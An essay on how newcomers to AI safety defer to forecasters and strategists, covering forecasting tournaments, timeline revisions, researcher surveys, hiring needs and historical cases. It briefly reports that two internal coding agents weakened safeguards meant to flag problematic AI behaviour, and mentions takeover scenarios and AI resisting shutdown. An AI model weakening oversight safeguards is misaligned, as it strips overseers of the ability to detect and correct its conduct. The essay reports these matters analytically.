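The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. The others were superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually good at predicting short-term events, mostly in world politics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages over four months, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, the median AI expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100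 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Nobody can score those two numbers yet, but the tournament also included short-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions had known answers when the institute published its first results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts (each judged on questions in their own field) and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance.

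The experts did better on AI, but both groups did badly. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
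| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four tests came out as they did largely because language models improved faster than people expected in 2022. Treated as a single test, they favour the experts' forecasts by about 2.5 to 1, which is a mild reason to trust the experts more on AI. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would raise this to about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the four tests were independent.

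The climate questions weaken that reason further. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, experts by more. Experts expected more technological progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate. They may simply have been more hopeful about both.

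Two other results are more useful to someone choosing whom to believe. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between the groups. For this sort of question, asking several people therefore matters more than which group they belong to. The typical individual, whether expert or superforecaster, was also less accurate than a formula that continued the existing trend. The institute points out that many of the questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly, which suit such a formula.

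The institute also compared forecasters' short-term accuracy with their views on long-term risk and found correlations that were all close to zero. The mathematician therefore can't settle the dispute over 3% and 0.38% by finding out who had the better record on benchmarks. Nanda looks for a record of correct predictions when judging strategists, but this result suggests that such a record is little help in answering the question he cares about most.

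### Newer forecasts, and the same mistake

Forecasters have had four more years to learn from their errors. Since 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its experts include economists, policy researchers and people from industry as well as AI scientists, so the panel is an imperfect test of technical knowledge.

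In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. A reader noted that this meant solving five of the fifteen problems, so the jump looks larger than it was.

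The panel did little better on its next attempt at a similar question. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. The figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the rise that the experts expected by December had happened before the survey closed.

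By then the superforecasters had come to expect about as much from AI as the experts did, and in places more. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030. Over nine months they had also raised their forecast of AI's effect on society about twice as much as the experts had. These answers show little sign of any advantage that technical knowledge may have given the experts in 2022.

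In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including some Todd had made as a panel member. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. The forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem like one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. The surveyed researchers were probably wrong about their own field by almost three decades.

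The company leaders came closest, but they also had the most to gain from the predictions. A newcomer who trusts them about speed has no particular reason to trust them about safety. Forecasters did better on the economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now.

Strategic reasoning can make a forecast worse. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* singles out Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents hadn't extrapolated the trend. Others had reasoned that labs would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This reasoning about incentives was sensible, but the reviewer guesses that it pushed their forecasts in the wrong direction.

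Forecasting is only one part of strategy. It gets so much attention here because it is the part that people can score. The mathematician could learn the exact month AI will overtake human researchers and still not know which projects would help by then, whether labs would use the results, or whether a treaty is possible. A good strategist might be a mediocre forecaster who notices a plan that others missed.

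### The strategists change their minds

Many in the field follow the timelines of people who are mostly not on expert panels. The best known are probably the members of the AI Futures Project, who published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Over the rest of 2025, three of its authors moved their forecasts later, towards the more cautious dates of FutureSearch, another forecasting group. In early 2026, two of the three moved theirs earlier again.

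The AI 2027 forecasters have been unusually willing to grade their own predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is reached when a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their dates had barely changed and that they were somewhat more confident in them.

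Less than three months later, they drastically revised their forecasts. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

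A revision this large doesn't prove that the forecasting was bad, since forecasters should change their minds on strong new evidence, and events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25. But Lifland and colleagues discuss what might have been wrong with their model rather than attributing the revision to bad luck, and they reach no firm conclusion. The August update also shows that greater confidence after better modelling and more data was a poor sign that the forecast would last.

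The agreement among those who revised may also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects new predictions from many people and describes them as reacting to the same METR report. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so if its central estimate is too high, many of these people will be wrong for the same reason. One of them is Paul Christiano, who now thinks AIs might take over within six to twelve months. A fellow who spent forty hours learning to predict Christiano's answers from his older writing would have learned some views that are now out of date.

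Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think people were inferring too much from them. In Tadepalli's view, the report is evidence that AI is automating AI research, but not about whether a system that does so would soon surpass experts at everything else. Progress in other fields may depend on collecting data that better programming can't supply. Lifland and colleagues do make a stronger claim than METR, giving a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

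### A project chosen on an old forecast

In August 2026 the mathematician might have used Kokotajlo's forecast to choose between two projects. One is a piece of theory that she would finish at the end of 2028, worth 10 if it is ready before a superhuman AI researcher arrives and nothing otherwise. The other is a tool that she could finish in four months, worth 3. Kokotajlo gave even odds that she would finish the theory in time, so its expected value was 5, and she chose it. If the November forecast lowers those odds to 20%, the theory's expected value falls to 2 and she should switch to the tool, although she has learned nothing new about either project.

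Working out her own timelines in August would probably not have saved her, since people who had done little else for years were just as surprised. She would have gained more from writing down, when she started, whose forecast she was using and at what point she would change her mind. People can keep believing that AGI will come "around 2029" long after the person they got the date from has abandoned it, so Benson-Tilsen's advice to name the people one follows helps here even if no critic ever reads the name. The theory is a better choice than the tool as long as the chance of finishing in time is above 30%, so she can ignore any revision that keeps the chance above that. Without such a threshold, she might have changed direction with every update since 2025 and finished nothing.

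She also has to decide how much weight to give each forecaster, which is a strategic judgement she can't avoid making herself. The median expert on the institute's panel expects AGI around 2050, if it comes this century at all. That forecast is for a more demanding milestone, an affordable system that outperforms most professionals in every desk job, and strictly it predicts when a majority of the panel will agree that one exists. If she thinks that only AI of that kind would make her theory useless, she might read the panel as giving her a 95% chance of finishing in time. If she gives equal weight to the panel's 95% and the AI Futures Project's 20%, her chance is about 58%, and she should carry on with the theory. She should switch only if she gives the AI Futures Project more than about 87% of the weight.

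## Surveys and interviews of people in the field

Many people in AI safety would struggle to name everyone they defer to, because they can't easily tell which of their beliefs came from their own reasoning. Several people have nonetheless asked them whom they defer to, and others have asked employers which kinds of researcher they are short of. None of the samples is representative, and most are small.

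### Fellows who might fail the test

The 2026 post on confusion describes one-to-one conversations its author had with roughly 75 fellows from five programmes: ERA, IAPS, GovAI, LASR and Pivotal. Some were about careers or the fellow's research, and others were casual. Some turned to questions like how hard alignment is. The author came away thinking that a large fraction of fellows couldn't explain a threat model, write their own or predict a senior researcher's views.

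The author gives no count and doesn't report testing anyone. Governance fellows were over-represented, and the author, who identifies with the confused fellow in the post, admits to projecting. The account could overstate confusion among fellows, because those who want a career chat may be less sure of themselves than others, or understate it, because the most confused have reasons to hide it.

A fellowship could easily get a better answer by having fellows write out a threat model in their first and last weeks, and paying someone outside the programme to grade both without knowing which came first. It could then check whether the fellows who scored well also produced better research. That question matters more for the division of labour, and the 75 conversations don't provide evidence on it.

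### What senior researchers think when they try not to defer

*Big Picture AI Safety* draws on interviews with 17 experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer chose them for variety of opinion and background, seniority, and ease of access, and asked them to answer from their own model of the world rather than rely on other people's opinions. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, although many of the interviewees criticised it. All the interviewees took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

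Seven of the 17 interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be much like the language models of the time, with improvements, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two explicitly disagreed with it. Four thought it likely that AI that can do AI research would reach superintelligence within months, days or even hours (a "hard takeoff"), and one thought it unlikely. The numbers don't add up to 17 because not every topic came up in every interview.

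People who disagree about the future may still agree about what to do. Two of the seven who expected improved language models thought the field should concentrate on them regardless of how likely they were to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can study a system that doesn't exist yet. A researcher who accepts that argument could work on language models while doubting that they will lead to human-level AI.

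Daniel Filan, one of the 17, suspected that the enthusiasm for language models was partly fashion. Not long before, many people had expected the first general AI to look like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because that was the exciting breakthrough then. Language models have since improved a lot, so the seven look closer to right for now. But Filan's worry applies to deference in general, because a newcomer who adopts the field's current expectation may just be following whatever impressed people most recently.

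The interviewees didn't agree on the field's mistakes either. One of the more common complaints was that there is too little independent thought. But a handful objected to the purpose of the interviews because they thought people in AI safety typically spend too much time on theories of impact. Researchers who think this are probably more likely to decline an hour-long interview about strategy, so the interviews may underrepresent them.

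Asking people not to defer probably made their answers more varied than the beliefs they act on. Someone who expects a hard takeoff, but gives weight to colleagues who don't, would have reported only their own view. This helps a newcomer who wants to average several opinions, because she is less likely to count the same opinion twice.

### Whom people say they follow

For *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) surveyed users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, in October 2022. The survey was open to anyone, and 91 respondents named, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines.

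The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky followed, well ahead of everyone else. Clarke also tried grouping Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together, because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. A respondent who named all three may have had closer to one independent source than three without realizing it.

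"Myself" is the hardest answer to interpret. People in this community get credit for having an inside view, so some may claim one, or believe they have one, when they don't. The survey also let respondents decide how much they had to check a borrowed opinion before counting it as their own. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, through which Clarke had recruited respondents, argued that technical reasons are nearly always "disguised testimonial evidence". On this account, someone who hears that AI is ten years away for some technical reason thinks the reason persuaded her, when she actually trusted the speaker. Clarke agreed and admitted doing this a lot.

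Other people report the same difficulty. A footnote to *Broad timelines* says that the forecaster usually states probabilities close to a non-deferring view, to avoid "deference cascades", but finds it hard to separate that view from a deferring one after talking to so many people. A reader of Clarke's results admitted that their own view depended heavily on two estimates they had heard, 2040 or 2050 from Cotra and five or seven years from Kokotajlo.

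Someone who followed Cotra would therefore have planned for at least ten more years than someone who followed Kokotajlo. Recent forecasts are much closer to Kokotajlo's, though fewer respondents followed him. Popularity was a poor guide here, but this is only one case. The survey is also four years old and predates *AI 2027*, which has probably changed whom people name.

### Experts who haven't met the arguments

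If the mathematician doesn't trust safety researchers to judge their own field's importance, she might ask the much larger group who do ordinary AI research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, out of 1,090 emailed. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and participants in the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

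Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average for four of them.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
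| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The gaps are wide, but all nine averages for the safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from just seven people. Only 10% of those surveyed replied, and people with strong feelings about the subject were probably more likely to do so.

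Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19% agreed with both. Someone could consistently hold both views if they expect catastrophes to come from systems less advanced than AGI. But agreeing that researchers should be concerned doesn't show what a respondent thinks they should work on.

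Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. In the detailed results, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which is inconsistent with the abstract's statement that 21% had heard of it. A third said the same of the alignment problem. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that people who want to communicate the risk should start by explaining the concepts.

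That might help, but the survey can't show that learning the concepts makes people worry. People who already worry are more likely to read about AI safety, and ERA fellows will have come across the terms in their fellowship. Someone could also understand why an AI might resist shutdown without knowing the term for it.

Knowing a concept's name doesn't prove that someone understands it, either. ERA was one of the programmes behind the 75 conversations, and its fellows presumably recognise the term "instrumental convergence". If the post on confusion is right, many of them still couldn't reconstruct the argument it belongs to.

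The mathematician has no neutral group of experts to defer to about the size of the risk. Many machine learning researchers haven't studied the arguments for it, while most safety researchers entered the field because they found those arguments convincing. Clarke's respondents seem to have discounted the views of machine learning researchers, since one reader was surprised by how few respondents deferred to the big surveys of AI researchers.

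### The people employers want

Employers have a more practical view of the division of labour, because they have to decide whom to hire. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues at the MATS fellowship, reports on 31 anonymous interviews from the winter and spring of that year with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists and policy experts. It sorts technical talent into three types. Connectors link theory to new research agendas. Iterators run experiments and develop an existing agenda. Amplifiers manage, coordinate and support other people's research.

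Safety teams at frontier labs most wanted Iterators, and so did organisations with fewer than ten staff. Organisations with ten to thirty staff most wanted Amplifiers. Even in independent research, Iterators ranked first and Connectors second. A participant in the discussion guessed that each new safety team at an existing organisation would need one or two Amplifiers and five to ten Iterators.

The interviews show how many jobs there are for each type, which is useful to someone looking for a job but doesn't show what would most reduce the risk. They therefore support a field with a few strategists and many technical contributors less strongly than they first appear to. A team that already has an agenda has little use for a second person who wants to set one, so employers would report low demand for Connectors whether their agendas were good or bad. If Wentworth is right that most of the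 field works on the wrong problems, its organisations would still want people to run the experiments.

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. Employers still strongly preferred Iterators. Demand for Amplifiers was growing, and most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. MATS calls research taste perhaps the most essential and elusive skill. It includes spotting promising directions and setting priorities without constant guidance.

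About 18 months after the 2024 report, Ryan Kidd of MATS said on the podcast Into AI Safety that Amplifiers were the "low hanging fruit" for people trying to build the field. This fits the 2025 interviews, in which organisations had plenty of promising junior applicants but too few experienced people to supervise them, so they hired only juniors who needed little supervision. More people are also arriving. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to move into the field. Most of these had responded to the authors' previous article, so they were already engaged.

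The shortage limits how many people can work by deferring. Nanda could use Chris Olah's way of thinking because Olah had time to work with him. If a senior researcher can properly supervise four people, a hundred newcomers need 25 such researchers. Those who don't get one may end up deferring to blog posts, and they can't learn from a blog post that their own experiment is badly designed. The mathematician's job offer is worth more than it might seem if someone on her friend's team has time to supervise her.

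The organisations also suggested that researchers would benefit from a broad view of the field, including forecasting, the economics of computing power, which threat models are plausible and which agendas address them. This is some evidence that employers want technical contributors to have a degree of strategic understanding. It is weaker evidence than a hiring decision, because an organisation can recommend strategic breadth to a training programme without giving up anything to get it.

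### When agents can run the experiments

Employers' expectations about Connectors depend on how quickly AI takes over execution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives some of the best figures on this. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

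OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Suppose a researcher delegates 40 monitoring tasks and 60 coding tasks, and later 60 monitoring and 40 coding. Her agents' success rate would rise from 47% to 57% even if they hadn't improved. So part of the reported rise may come from people learning what agents are good at, though a doubling in seven months is large enough that better agents probably account for much of it.

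Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development led by its model Claude. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts this share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. Both companies are measuring work at a frontier lab, much of which is aimed at making AI more capable, and agents may be better or worse at safety research.

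So far, research directions seem to come mostly from people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. Researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report also complained about agents' research judgement and "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

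If agents speed up execution and people still do the judging, judgement takes up a larger share of each project. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, one to choose the question and interpret the results and nine to build and run the experiments. If agents cut the nine weeks to one, the project takes two weeks, and judgement goes from a tenth of the work to half. Even if execution were instant, the researcher could finish only one project a week. More generally, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks.

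That doesn't mean she should spend more of her week on strategy. If agents triple what she gets out of an hour, they do so on good and bad projects alike, so spending a fifth of her time on strategy still has to make the rest 25% more valuable to break even. If the agents keep working while she thinks, and can do half of what she would have achieved with them, she loses only a tenth of her research and the gain she needs falls to about 11%. How much she can leave them alone is uncertain, since over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before OpenAI's September report had needed at least one human intervention.

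### What might become scarce instead

Choosing well could also matter less if methods become easier to test. Suppose only one of ten candidate methods works. If a team can test only one, a researcher whose first choice is right 30% of the time is three times as useful as someone who picks at random. If agents can test all ten in a weekend, the team finds the one that works no matter who chooses, and good taste saves only some computing power.

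Trying many methods can replace judgment only if the test shows which method is right. Agents can try ten ways to speed up training and measure the results, but they can't try ten plans for surviving superintelligence or test a safety method on models that don't exist yet. Quick experiments can therefore replace a good deal of research taste but not much strategy. Employers who tell MATS that they need "taste" may mostly mean the ability to choose the next experiment.

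The ability to check research may become scarcer than the ability to choose what to work on. The Rundown AI points to the mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians have programs that can check a formal proof, but safety researchers often have to judge whether an experiment measured the right thing, and may have to do so when the agent's own conduct is in question. EconoTimes also reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A technical contributor who can spot that kind of change would be valuable even if she had no view about which research agenda is best.

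The 2025 MATS interviews suggest that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones, because they noticed and corrected badly designed code that juniors often accepted.

Agents that choose research directions well would be the strongest evidence against a lasting human advantage in choosing them. OpenAI's interviewees said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so a newcomer who spends two years learning to pick research directions may finish just as agents catch up.

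Outsiders can't easily judge how close that is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Strategy may take longer to automate than the choice of experiments, because there is little feedback on strategy, either for people to learn from or for developers to train an AI on. But an AI that had read everything on the subject might still give better advice than most of the people newcomers defer to now.

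MATS could test its interviewees' prediction by asking again in late 2027. If employers still want Iterators most, or have mainly hired people to check agents' work, then easier execution will not have made Connectors the scarce type. One reader of the 2025 report asked what would happen if the expected jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers never appeared. MATS replied that its earlier findings had been roughly right, but that predictions like these can change.

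The organisations MATS interviewed also expect to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Those jobs are where researchers have usually gained the experience that makes senior staff good at directing agents. If organisations stop offering them, they will need another way to train the people they say they are short of.

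## Two histories of technical workers who deferred

Around 2016 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. When people asked why, he gave the impressive answer that a better theory would show what kinds of agent are possible and which keep their goals as they change themselves, so researchers would know how to set an AI's values. In *The problem of graceful deference* he wishes he had started with a plainer answer: "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that". He also found the subject interesting and knew some mathematics.

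He still considers the impressive answer true and useful, but it wasn't his main reason for picking the subject, and his listeners couldn't know that. He suspects that the whole field followed Yudkowsky in putting too much effort into technical research and too little into "social victory", which means convincing everyone not to build AGI. He calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, but says that deferring to him still went badly.

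### How one opinion comes to look like five

Suppose a newcomer in 2016 gives even odds that decision theory is worth a career, and thinks a careful researcher is twice as likely to recommend it if it is as if it isn't. Five researchers recommend it. If each reached that conclusion independently, she should double her odds five times, to 32 to 1, or 97%. If all five took it from Yudkowsky, as Bob and Charlie took theirs from Alice, she should double them only once, to 2 to 1, or 67%. If all five give her polished technical reasons, she can't tell which calculation applies.

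She may also get a false idea of what the field has considered. Five people who explain at length why they do decision theory sound as if they have compared it with a campaign against AGI and found the campaign less promising, but perhaps none of them ever made the comparison. A field can neglect an option for years this way, because everyone assumes somebody else has looked into it.

Followers can also misread the person they follow. In *Dangers of deference* (2022), Benson-Tilsen points out that they often guess a leader's beliefs from the leader's actions. Someone who saw Yudkowsky doing decision theory might have concluded that he wanted every able mathematician to do it, whether or not that was true. If followers name their source, others can check what the source believes.

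Benson-Tilsen thinks people hide their deference partly because they feel they aren't allowed to defer. He supports reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in human reproduction, and people tell him that it will lead to inequality or that parents will pressure their children. When he answers, they stay uncomfortable until they think of another objection. He suspects that they are deferring to society's disapproval, but make up reasons because they feel they ought to have their own. He thinks such deference is usually right on a moral question someone hasn't studied. He admits that he can't tell what any particular person is thinking, and an advocate has an obvious motive to believe that his critics have no real objection. Still, the credit people in AI safety get for having an inside view probably creates a similar pressure to hide deference.

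### Deferring out loud

*Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen's follow-up from the same month, suggests practices for people who are going to defer anyway. They first have to notice that they are deferring, and Benson-Tilsen lists some signs that hint at this but don't prove it. The mathematician may be deferring about timelines if the subject makes her think of a person before an argument, if she can't think what would change her mind, if she feels nervous about saying the opposite, or if she feels slightly smug when she explains to a newcomer what informed people think.

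Once she has noticed that she is deferring, she can say so and name the person she follows. If a colleague disputes her claim that AGI is three years away, she can refer the colleague to the forecaster she trusts instead of improvising a defence. Benson-Tilsen wants people to treat this as a respectable reply. In exchange, he would hold the forecaster more strictly to the rule of either answering objections or changing one's mind, though he sees a difficulty if the forecaster never asked for followers.

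She can also say what would make her stop deferring. She may be unable to assess an argument about chip supply, but she can notice if the forecaster makes obvious mistakes or has often made plausible arguments that turned out to be wrong. Benson-Tilsen compares the person she follows to a steward. The forecaster looks after her judgement on this question for now, but she remains responsible for it, keeps track of how well the arrangement is working, and can end it.

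If she has something of her own to add, she should keep it separate. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of someone who says alignment is hard, when it would be more accurate to say that every expert whose writing makes sense to her thinks so and that she hasn't tried it herself. Her listener would then know that she has only judged whose writing makes sense. For the same reason, anyone who moves a probability towards other people's estimates should also report the original number. Sometimes she can avoid deferring by making a weaker claim. If her project would be useful whether AGI takes three years or fifteen, she can defend it without relying on anyone else's forecast.

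These habits take little time, but nobody has tested whether they help, and Benson-Tilsen says he uses them only a bit. He has watched many newcomers at workshops ask established researchers what was important. He tried to show them that they were "downloading a consensus to defer to", but never really found a way to get it across, and people who don't realise they are deferring can't announce it.

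One reader saw some value in the old habit. The reader thought people should give the best arguments for what they are doing, even if other reasons persuaded them, so that others can test those arguments. Benson-Tilsen replied that people should give both the best arguments and the reasons that persuaded them where they can. In 2016 he could have done so by adding one sentence to his explanation.

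### Whether they had to defer at all

Wei Dai, who was already writing about AI risk in those years, thought this was a poor example. In a comment on the post, he argued that people who planned to spend their careers on the problem could have become experts on the main strategic questions first. He listed several mistakes by Yudkowsky that he had found obvious and argued against at the time. Yudkowsky had aimed to win by building a safe AGI, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to build one. He had thought a small team could win that race while also solving safety. And he had expected faster progress on problems such as decision theory, which Dai considers far from solved about 16 years later. Dai also blamed Yudkowsky's confident style for some of the deference.

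Benson-Tilsen answered that all these questions are very hard and that becoming an expert in even one would take at least a career, so he could hardly have done it before starting. In his view, some deference is probably unavoidable, but a lot of the deference that happened was bad, including his own to Yudkowsky. He wants people to defer less and also to reduce the harm in other ways. He added that between about 2016 and 2019 he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer.

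Dai asked for more than his objection requires. A young researcher didn't have to become an expert to ask what would happen if other people copied the plan to build AGI first. But Dai seeing the problem doesn't show that most newcomers could have, and a newcomer who read both Dai and Yudkowsky would still have had to decide which of them to believe. Dai asked whether it had taken a rare strategic mind to spot the mistakes, or whether admiration for Yudkowsky had kept people from seeing them, and nobody in the discussion settled the question.

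Dai's experience also suggests a limit to open labelling. He knew whose views he was disputing and did so in public, yet people went on deferring to Yudkowsky. A label lets critics know whose views to dispute, but it changes little unless the people deferring follow the argument and are prepared to stop deferring to whoever loses it. Saying in advance what would end one's deference may therefore matter more than naming the person.

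This history rests mainly on one participant's recollection, nine years later. Dai partly supports this account, agreeing that people deferred to Yudkowsky too much and that the technical plan was a mistake, but he was arguing from his own long-standing disagreements. Nobody seems to have asked the other people who worked on decision theory then why they chose it. It is unclear how far Yudkowsky's influence hurt the neglected option. Benson-Tilsen credits him more than anyone else for the present chances of social victory, because he built the community that worries about AGI. A commenter replied that one of that community's main effects may have been to draw young people into AI. Even if the field had put more into persuasion in 2016, the public might not have listened to warnings about systems that nobody had yet seen.

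### Building a bomb in compartments

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, had less freedom than decision theorists to discuss their doubts with colleagues. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that the Army ordered scientists at its Chicago laboratory to meet only in twos and threes. John Simpson, a young physicist there, didn't know that senior colleagues such as James Franck and Leo Szilard were already discussing the same worries he had about the bomb.

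The project moved fast. It grew from a very modest grant in October 1939 to a programme costing two billion dollars, according to a study republished by the U.S. Army (1957). In June 1945, seven Chicago scientists wrote in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that the first stage of producing nuclear explosives needed roughly three years. The first bomb exploded in a test on 16 July 1945.

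The Manhattan Project shows that a large organisation can divide a hard technical problem among specialists, most of whom have no say in its purpose, and solve it within a few years. It is harder to tell how much of the speed came from deference, because the project also had enormous resources and its physicists knew what they had to produce. For a rough comparison, the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) reports that German scientists also researched fission, but their government never formed a coherent strategy, and they were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. This suggests that somebody has to set a direction and stick to it, but not that the Manhattan Project would have slowed down much if its physicists had spent an afternoon a month discussing what the bomb was for.

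### Who noticed that the reason had gone

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos from Britain, wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that Hitler wouldn't dare use one. As Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account*, his doubts began in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. By the end of the year Rotblat was satisfied that the Germans had given up on a bomb, and he asked to leave.

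The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier that accused Rotblat of spying. Rotblat could show that much of it was invented, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

Rotblat learned why others had stayed from conversations before and long after he left. Most often, they were curious to see whether the calculations were right. Some hoped that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of these people part of a minority with a social conscience. He thought the majority were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was writing forty years later and, having left himself, may have judged those who stayed too harshly. But Byers also finds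 that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue. She reports that Richard Feynman said shortly before his death that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

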